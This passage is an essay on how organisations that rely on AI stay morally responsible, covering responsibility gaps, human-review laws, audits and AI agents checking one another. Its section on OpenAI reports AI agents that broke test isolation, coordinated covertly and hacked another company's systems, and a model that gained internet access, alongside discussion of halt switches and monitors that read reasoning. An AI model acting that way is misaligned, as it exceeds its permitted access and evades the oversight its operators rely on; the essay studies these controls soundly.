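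Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, explains several difficulties with tracing. Parents whose children a company has injured blame it for the injuries, not for a staffing decision from years ago. The managers often could not have foreseen the particular injury. Tracing can also assign too much blame. On this approach, someone who takes heroin once, knowing it is addictive, would seem fully to blame for every wrong the addiction later leads to.

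The robber did not foresee killing the teller, so De Haan's argument depends on the contentious claim that people can be responsible for a particular wrong without having foreseen it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, whether people must foresee the consequences of their behaviour to be responsible for them is one of the two most significant debates about knowledge and responsibility.

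A company can be at fault for not foreseeing what no employee could have foreseen. In a separate article, de Haan argues that a group can be culpably ignorant even when none of its members is. At the toymaker, one manager might know that the software closes any complaint that does not mention an injury, while another knows that parents usually report loose eyes before anyone gets hurt. Neither manager has been careless, but the company had both facts and should have put them together. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse as evidence about automation bias and lost skills spreads, so a firm that removes its checks now has less excuse than one that did so in 2015.

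### A duty to keep the capacity

If organisations had a standing duty to maintain their own moral capacity, they could be held responsible for weakening it even if no one could identify a single decision that caused the damage. De Haan takes the idea from Aristotle, who thought that people are responsible for maintaining their moral capabilities as well as for their actions. The philosopher Thomas Donaldson applied it to companies, which must maintain the policies, rules and procedures that let them make moral judgments. Under such a duty, an organisation is negligent if it restructures without considering whether evidence of harm will still reach the people who make decisions, even if it meant no harm.

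The toymaker breaks this duty every year that nobody examines what the software has closed. In the early years it can still recognise that it ought to look. By the tenth year it may no longer be able to, and it is then doubtful whether it still has the duty. *Group Agents, Moral Competence, and Duty-bearers* (2023) argues that an agent must be morally competent to bear duties at all, which requires sufficient control over updating its goals. The duty therefore matters most before the toymaker loses this capacity.

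It also explains blame for neglect better than blame for the injuries that follow. If two toymakers neglect customer complaints equally but only one sells a toy that hurts a child, both have failed in the same duty to the same degree. Anyone who thinks the company whose toy hurt the child deserves more blame needs a further reason, and tracing is the obvious candidate, though its difficulties remain.

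Penalties can give companies an incentive to neglect this duty. *Dealing with corporations' ability to undermine their own moral capacity*, an essay written for graduate course applications, argues that if the law punishes companies more severely for harm they knew about, they gain by not finding out. Its example is Instagram's internal research on teenagers' mental health. Suppose a company would be fined £3 million for a harmful product if its own researchers had reported the danger, and £1 million if they had not. Closing the research department before it reported the danger would then reduce the fine by £2 million. The essay proposes the same penalty for the harm whether or not the company knew about it, and an additional penalty for a company that has failed to maintain an appropriate moral capacity.

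This is a sensible correction to the incentives. The sanction for the harm holds a company accountable without blaming it, so it can apply even if the company no longer understands what it did wrong. The further sanction is harder to justify as blame when the company lacks that understanding, so the essay proposes that the law require every corporation to keep enough moral capacity to understand the duty.

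### Blameworthy because it cannot see

Piovarchy rejects the first premise. A hypothetical company, ACME, has a constitution that forbids it to consider any reason for protecting the environment. It cuts down a rainforest and pollutes the groundwater, and it cannot do otherwise. The local villagers still seem right to blame it, even after they learn about the constitution. A second company, Wonka, poisons a river but has an excuse, because it does not understand what its waste does and has no reason to think it should check.

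On Piovarchy's *attributionist* view, blame depends on the evaluative judgment an action expresses. ACME knows that the poison will harm people and dumps it anyway, which shows it does not count their suffering as a reason to stop. Wonka's conduct expresses no such judgment. ACME's inability to consider certain reasons therefore gives it no excuse, and may be what the villagers blame it for.

Philosophers who think blame requires control argue that blame is unpleasant, and that nobody deserves unpleasant treatment for what they could not avoid. Piovarchy replies that this matters much less for a group, which feels no pain and whose interests count for less than a person's. That seems right about a public rebuke. Piovarchy, who has defended the control view elsewhere, suggests that we might require control for blaming people but not groups.

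We can also hold such a group responsible in a more limited way. Knudsen (2023), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, uses the term "group psychopaths" for groups that can deliberate and decide but cannot recognise and respond to moral reasons. Following the philosopher David Shoemaker, Knudsen distinguishes several kinds of responsibility, each requiring different capacities. A group psychopath is not a full moral agent, but it can still answer for its judgments, so we may properly disapprove of those judgments. Other responses, such as resentment at its lack of regard for others, are appropriate only if the group has a capacity for empathy, which it may lack.

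The responsibility of an organisation that relies on AI depends largely on what it still knows. If the rent agency's managers know that the software ignores hospital stays and carry on using it, the agency resembles ACME. The department behind Robodebt is a real example, since its own lawyers had warned it. If the software has cut the agency off from the evidence, the agency looks more like Wonka, and attributionism seems to excuse it. Unlike Wonka, though, an organisation that has dismantled its own checks usually has a reason to check. To blame it, an attributionist would have to say that its failure to do so shows how little it cares about claimants, which comes close to accepting the duty to maintain moral capacity.

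An agency's values are also harder to infer when the judgment came from a supplier. Suppose the supplier's model gives no weight to the harm that a delay does to honest claimants, and nobody at the agency has discussed this. The managers' silence is much stronger evidence of the agency's values if they knew that somebody had to choose a weight than if they thought they were buying a neutral forecast. Piovarchy also allows that a group whose decisions are too haphazard is less of an agent and may fall outside the practice of blame. That might apply to a company run by models that reverse their decisions when somebody rewords the question.

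### Blame that helps to create the capacity

Parents scold a young child for breaking a promise before the child fully understands what a promise is, partly because this is how children come to understand promises. Pettit gives a similar developmental reason for holding some groups responsible before they are fully fit for it. Treating them as if they were responsible can lead them to develop the self-awareness and self-regulation that responsibility requires. He applies this reasoning even to national peoples, which he regards as only embryonic group agents.

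For the rent agency, this could work quite directly. If claimants, reporters and members of parliament keep demanding to know why it refused claims from people in hospital, it may have to appoint somebody who can find out. An agency that had the capacity to explain its decisions a few years ago may recover it sooner than a new organisation could build it.

The comparison with children is weak in one respect. Children usually grow up whether or not their parents handle blame well, but an agency has no similar tendency to mature, and budget pressure may discourage it from doing so. Blame also has to reach somebody who can act on it. It will not develop the agency's capacities if a language model answers every angry letter with an apology and no manager reads the letters. In any case, Pettit gives a reason to *treat* the agency as responsible, which does not show that it was responsible when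 it refused the claims.

### Responsibility gaps and List's proposal

If none of these replies succeeds in a given case, a responsibility gap remains. List adapts a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a gap occurs whenever:

1. a "merely minimal agent" does something, meaning an entity that can act but does not count as a bearer of responsibility;
2. no one else is fully responsible for it; and
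3. a normal human person who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it.

A hurricane does not create a responsibility gap, because it is not an agent, but a dog that bites a child may create one. Himmelreich accepts this because he does not think all gaps are equally worrying. An AI system can be the kind of agent that a gap requires, and so can an organisation that has lost its moral capacity.

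Most of the dispute concerns the second clause. List identifies the people responsible for an AI system by the same roles he uses for groups, which are enacting, authorising and designing. They may therefore include its operators, owners, regulators and programmers. These people must take due care before the system starts operating, and may have further responsibilities if it does harm. But the system may do harm even if all of them were careful. List compares them with parents, who help shape their children but are not normally responsible for what the children do as adults.

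List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility, or if legal representatives take on full responsibility for them. Assets or insurance would have to back this responsibility. Where moral AI is unrealistic, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if they were not at fault, as food companies sometimes must. He wants to prevent anyone from escaping liability by blaming the algorithm.

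*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's article, objects to both options. Requiring moral AI could keep useful systems out of hospitals, where human staff already misdiagnose and injure many patients. The comment describes reasoning AI as largely conceptual, which is no longer true. Its medical example does not depend on that claim, because a system that prevents misdiagnoses is worth having whether or not it is a moral agent.

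The objection to transferring liability is stronger. List's argument starts from cases in which designers, owners and operators are not fully responsible, but strict liability makes one of them fully liable anyway. According to the comment, this is especially unfair when the harm is as great as that from a mistaken military strike. Some members of a company have agreed to answer for what it does, and the members together make up the company. An AI system has no such members. The most plausible form of transfer is to have the company behind the system answer for its output, but that is ordinary corporate responsibility. The transfer fills the responsibility gap only by relying on principles of group responsibility that need their own justification. If the aim is to compensate patients, a no-fault insurance scheme could do so without making anyone liable.

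The comment is persuasive about blame, since a contract can transfer a debt but not guilt. List could reply that a debt is enough to make owners and operators careful. But if responsibility for AI systems ultimately rests with the organisations that make or use them, the condition of those organisations matters much more. A hospital that can no longer judge its diagnostic software can still pay a patient's claim, but its staff may be unable to say whether the hospital should have trusted the diagnosis.

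### When a nearby person takes the blame

When an organisation is not blamed, an employee may be blamed instead and become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, although the employee protects the automated system and the organisation behind it.

The caseworker with 240 refusals a day is in this position. Suppose a newspaper reports that the agency refused a man in intensive care, and the agency announces that it has disciplined the caseworker who signed the letter. She seems to fit List's enacting role because her name is on the decision, but she did not know the man was in hospital and had no time to find out. The managers who set her workload contributed more to the refusal. People direct their anger at the software in an ethics sink and at her in a moral crumple zone, and in both cases nobody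 examines the workload.

Transferring liability can create a legal crumple zone. If the agency may name any employee as the person responsible for its software, it has a reason to name someone junior. A representative who cannot switch the system off, change its settings or demand more staff has no means of meeting the responsibility they have taken on.

Some employees do deserve blame, as the sleeping assistant bosun of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* did. The caseworker's share depends on what she could have found out and changed. She would have little excuse if she had signed without looking when she had ten minutes for the file, the notes on her screen and the power to reverse the refusal.

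Punishing her for more than her share may also make the agency less capable. If it dismisses her, it loses someone who could have explained how the refusal came about. Her colleagues may decide that it is safest to follow the software and record that they did, since a caseworker who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will answer for the mistake alone.

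## Arrangements that keep an organisation answerable

Many laws and policies let an organisation use software in serious decisions as long as someone in the caseworker's position reviews each output. The assumption is that the reviewer will catch the software's mistakes and supply the judgment it lacks. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such documents: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents concerning controversial American risk scores. He concluded that most research contradicts the assumption behind them.

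### What the law asks of reviewers

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone. The best known is the European Union's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Read literally, such a rule no longer applies once any person has signed the decision, so organisations have an incentive to add a reviewer who changes nothing. The UK's data protection regulator has said that Article 22 still applies when the human review is only a rubber stamp. Twelve of the laws let people ask for human review afterwards, but this helps only those who know about the right and can use it.

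Another 14 documents emphasise the reviewer's discretion. A Canadian directive, for example, required a person to make the final decision when federal agencies used software in high-impact cases. The other seven, including a Washington State law on facial recognition and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh everything relevant to the case.

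Green doubts that any of these arrangements does much good. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled risk scores to detain people whom the software had recommended for release. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In experiments, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

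Review also can't make up for a system that is usually wrong. Detroit's police chief admitted that the city's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time, which would mean four correct matches in every 100. Even an investigator who rejected 90% of the wrong matches and none of the right ones would pass on about ten wrong matches and four right ones. When a false match led to a wrongful arrest, the police chief and the system's suppliers blamed the investigators.

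### How officials treat advice they doubt

Green's evidence includes both people who defer too much to software and people who overrule it for bad reasons. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for both tendencies in experiments about teachers. In the first, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers found no sign of automation bias. In the second, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants tended to follow the prediction when it forecast poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction made little difference. This *selective adherence* is a serious problem for human review, because reviewers let through the errors that match their prejudices.

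Police officers showed a milder version of the same tendency in an experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, *‘Just like I thought’* (2023). The researchers asked 124 Dutch officers where to intercept offenders fleeing a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. Each crime had two possible locations, and a mock AI system recommended one. The researchers knew from interviews which location police would expect to be right. Cash machine robbers, for example, usually flee in fast cars by the motorway. The system randomly recommended either the expected location or the other one, with or without an explanation.

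Over 294 decisions, officers rated their trust in expected recommendations at 5.25 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.87 for unexpected ones. Explanations made no significant difference. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, though this result was only just statistically significant.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Their figures support a weaker claim, since 4.87 is still well above the midpoint of the scale. Neither location was the correct answer, and the analysis left out a group of officers who had received no recommendation, so we can't tell from the experiment whether officers would have corrected a faulty system or done better without one. The results suggest they judged the advice partly by their own experience. They may do so less as they get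 used to a tool, since Selten and colleagues note that automation bias mainly occurs in fields that have long used reliable systems.

A later predictive-policing study, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), compared how retired police officers and lay users responded to explanations in words, pictures or both. Combining words and pictures raised the officers' trust but did not improve their decisions, and none of the formats helped either group match their trust to what the system deserved. The two policing studies give managers little reason to expect that adding an explanation will turn a passive reviewer into a good one.

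There is also evidence for human review. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate, and Green acknowledges an evaluation in which they overrode many of its errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) also cites research on over-reliance. Complex tasks and time pressure may increase it, and having to answer to other people for a decision reduces it. An organisation can change at least the time pressure and whether staff have to answer for their decisions.

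### When individual review is more than a formality

Whether review reduces mistakes depends on how often the reviewer is right when she disagrees with the system. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong outputs that she corrects, and *b* the share of right outputs that she overturns by mistake. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

*ea* > (1 − *e*)*b*.

Suppose the rent agency's software is wrong in 10% of its refusals, and a caseworker mistakenly overturns 5% of the correct ones. She must then catch more than 45% of the wrong refusals to reduce the total number of mistakes. If a better system is wrong in only 1% of its refusals and she still overturns 5% of the correct ones, she would increase the total even if she caught every wrong refusal, because she would add almost five mistakes for every one the software made.

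That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they aren't. Leaving a hospital patient without rent money may be ten times as bad as paying somebody who doesn't qualify. If so, the left-hand side of the inequality is ten times as large, and with the first system the reviewer needs to catch only 4.5% of the wrong refusals. So an agency can have a good reason to keep a lenient reviewer even if she lowers its overall accuracy, but it should say openly that her job is to prevent wrong refusals.

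How often reviewers disagree with a system is a poor measure of how well they review it, although some official guidance says that reviewers who almost always agree are not really reviewing. If software is wrong 10% of the time, a perfect reviewer would overturn 10% of its decisions and leave no mistakes. A reviewer who overturned 10% at random would raise the error rate to 18%, and a manager who looked only at how often each disagreed could not tell them apart. It would be better to add files with known mistakes to the queue, without telling the reviewers, and count how many they catch.

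Green mentions a promising way to improve review, in which people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion. The radiologists in the hospital study did this, although only the lung specialists then had the time and the images to investigate disagreements. A reviewer is most useful when she has information that the system lacks, such as what the claimant told her on the telephone, and the power to act on it. This fits Schmitz and Bryson's requirement that staff be able to verify what a system produces. Her review is a formality if she sees only the system's output, has two minutes to check it and risks her job by disagreeing.

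### Safeguards beyond the individual reviewer

Green proposes moving the main check from the human reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification explaining why the algorithm suits them, with evidence that the planned human review works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. If an algorithm is unfit for the purpose, the agency should reject it instead of adding a reviewer.

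Requiring approval before adoption puts the burden on the people who chose the system, but it depends on their justification being honest. The Australian Cabinet approved a written proposal for Robodebt after officials had removed the description of the averaging method. Approval at that stage also cannot show whether a model will drift later. An organisation needs other arrangements for that, each of which protects a somewhat different part of its fitness to bear duties.

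| Arrangement | Test it mainly protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Named people can change or stop the system | Acting on moral reasons | Lost output, including from needless stops |
| The organisation states its reasons and defends them | Its own judgments | Delay, and exposure of weak reasons |
| Successful appeals reach the system's designers | Self-correction | Reopening old decisions and compensating people |
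| Outsiders audit the system | Self-correction | Staff time and access to private files |
| Staff regularly decide some cases unaided | Noticing moral reasons | Slower work |

Public satisfaction is a weak test of whether an organisation's reasons are good. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, one with 1,005 participants, and found that explanations of any kind increased people's trust. They suggest that people may simply appreciate the effort to explain. If so, a language model could raise trust in the rent agency by writing a pleasant explanation for every refusal, even if nobody there had thought about the harm that delays cause. The agency has a better claim to be exercising its own judgment if an official has to answer questions from claimants' lawyers about the figure it chose,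 and can change the figure if she has no good answer.

A successful appeal should prompt the organisation to look for other people harmed by the same fault. If a tribunal rules that the rent agency must allow for hospital stays, the agency could search its files for similar refusals and reopen them, whether or not those claimants appealed. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, suggests a similar practice for research by AI agents, in which a scientific record would link every correction to the later work that relied on the contested finding. Törnberg also warns that appeals may repeat the original bias unless they are truly independent. Publishing tribunal rulings, as Australia's Royal Commission recommended after Robodebt, should make it harder for an agency to overlook a ruling, but officials must still be willing to apply it to people who did not appeal.

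*Audit.* An auditor can examine decisions that nobody has challenged, but finding rare faults requires large samples. If a fault affects one refusal in 200, an auditor who reads 100 random refusals has only a 39% chance of finding one with the fault. A 95% chance requires reading about 600, which would take 100 hours at ten minutes each. Software could search many more files once somebody knew what to look for. A human auditor is more useful for noticing a kind of hardship that nobody has thought of, though only if the file records it or the auditor speaks to the claimant.

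*Unaided work.* The rent agency could ask each caseworker to decide 5% of her 240 daily cases before seeing the software's answer. At ten minutes each, those 12 cases would take two hours, so the agency would have to hire more staff or make claimants wait longer. In return, it could keep comparing its caseworkers' decisions with the software's, and it would have staff who could take over if the software failed. Schmitz and Bryson point out that a supplier may go bankrupt or lose interest in a product that a government depends on. Occasional practice is less certain to preserve people's skills. The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they still worked without AI on some days, but the study could not establish why.

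### OpenAI's power to stop its models

The power to stop an AI system protects an organisation's ability to act on the reasons it recognises. OpenAI recently had to use that power. In July 2026, about 1,200 of its AI agents took part in internal cybersecurity tests in which each was supposed to work in isolation. As Törnberg recounts, they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information about the tests.

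In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was pausing training of its most advanced models and moving resources to safety. The company's statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited the intrusion and early signs that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access.

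OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out a halt order. It connects all the research workloads in which models produce output, and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI also built the system to stop output if it breaks down. This is valuable because in many organisations work carries on when a check fails. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, for example, left port because nobody had told him the doors were open.

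The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the job, and recognising the danger may take much longer. OpenAI put the computing overhead of its new safety monitoring at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Part of this monitoring relies on reading models' reasoning, which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has acknowledged does not always reveal their motives accurately. A fast switch therefore helps the company act on a danger more than it helps the company notice one.

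OpenAI also wants its staff to justify continuing a training run, rather than continue until they find a reason to stop. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, the company said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a *safety case*, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI. The November account adds reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release.

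The pauses are better evidence than the written procedures that OpenAI can really stop, since they took time from its most valuable work. But OpenAI writes the safety arguments, judges them and profits if it decides to continue. A company that pauses alone may also fall behind its competitors, which could make the next pause harder. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, argued in August that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Outside assessment would make OpenAI less dependent on its own judgment, and the company has announced support for California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

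### Separate duties for AI agents

Organisations can also divide duties among AI agents so that one checks another. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system that writes documents this way. One agent, the Composer, drafts a text from source material. Another, the Corroborator, compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support. If the draft passes, a third agent, the Critic, scores it out of 100 for clarity and for how well it does what the user asked. The cycle normally repeats until the score reaches 85.

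The Critic has no function for opening the source files, so it cannot use evidence from them to fill gaps in the argument. Human organisations separate roles for similar reasons, but they have to trust people to comply. A peer reviewer, for instance, can look up who wrote an anonymous paper.

The system completed 327 of 474 tasks, at an average cost of 29 cents each. The Corroborator rejected 52% of the 733 documents it examined for at least one unsupported claim. In the 98 tasks with a full set of scores, the Critic's rating rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last.

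In one task, a user asked for a summary of a literature review, but the source contained only search results. The Composer first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected them. On the third attempt, the Composer only listed the papers, which scored 28 points. On the fourth, it refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and the Critic gave this response 85. Nobody had told the Composer to refuse, although the system had access to writing about institutional design that may have suggested the idea.

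These results are less impressive than they look. Waites treats the nearly even split between rejected and accepted documents as a sign of genuine quality control, but random verdicts would produce the same split. Somebody would have to check the Corroborator's verdicts against the sources independently to know whether they were right. Scores were also bound to rise because the process continued until they were high, and the Critic was grading revisions that followed its own advice. Waites acknowledges that the study had no controlled comparison, used one family of models and relied on human supervision throughout. The system also drafted the article about itself. Srinivasan and colleagues did compare different arrangements, and found that review among agents was unreliable and that giving one agent authority over safety worked better.

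Even a perfect Corroborator would check only whether a decision matched its sources. At the rent agency, it would confirm that the man's payslip for March was missing and approve the refusal. If the file didn't mention his hospital stay, this division of labour wouldn't bring it to the agency's attention. Separate duties can make an organisation's factual claims much more reliable, but the organisation still needs a caseworker, an appeal or some other way to learn what the file leaves out.

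Törnberg sets out seven principles for organising AI agents, including independent judgments, open criticism, appeals and human control over the agents' purposes. Some human methods of keeping order will not transfer easily. An agent has no lasting reputation to lose if its operator can copy it, replace it or change its identity. Törnberg would therefore hold the people or organisations that operate agents accountable and record which model did what. The principles can also backfire. For example, requiring agents to review others' work before publishing their own could produce many superficial reviews.

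The article proposes experiments but reports no results. Researchers would place matched groups of agents under different rules and measure both what the groups achieve and whether they keep to the objectives that people have set. Törnberg already runs an experimental journal for AI researchers that applies five of the principles. Such experiments would be much easier to control than comparisons between human institutions, which differ in their people and history as well as their rules. Törnberg recognises that the experiments could not establish whether the objectives are legitimate. For the rent agency, they might show which rules make agents apply its policy faithfully, but people would still have to decide how much harm to honest claimants is acceptable.
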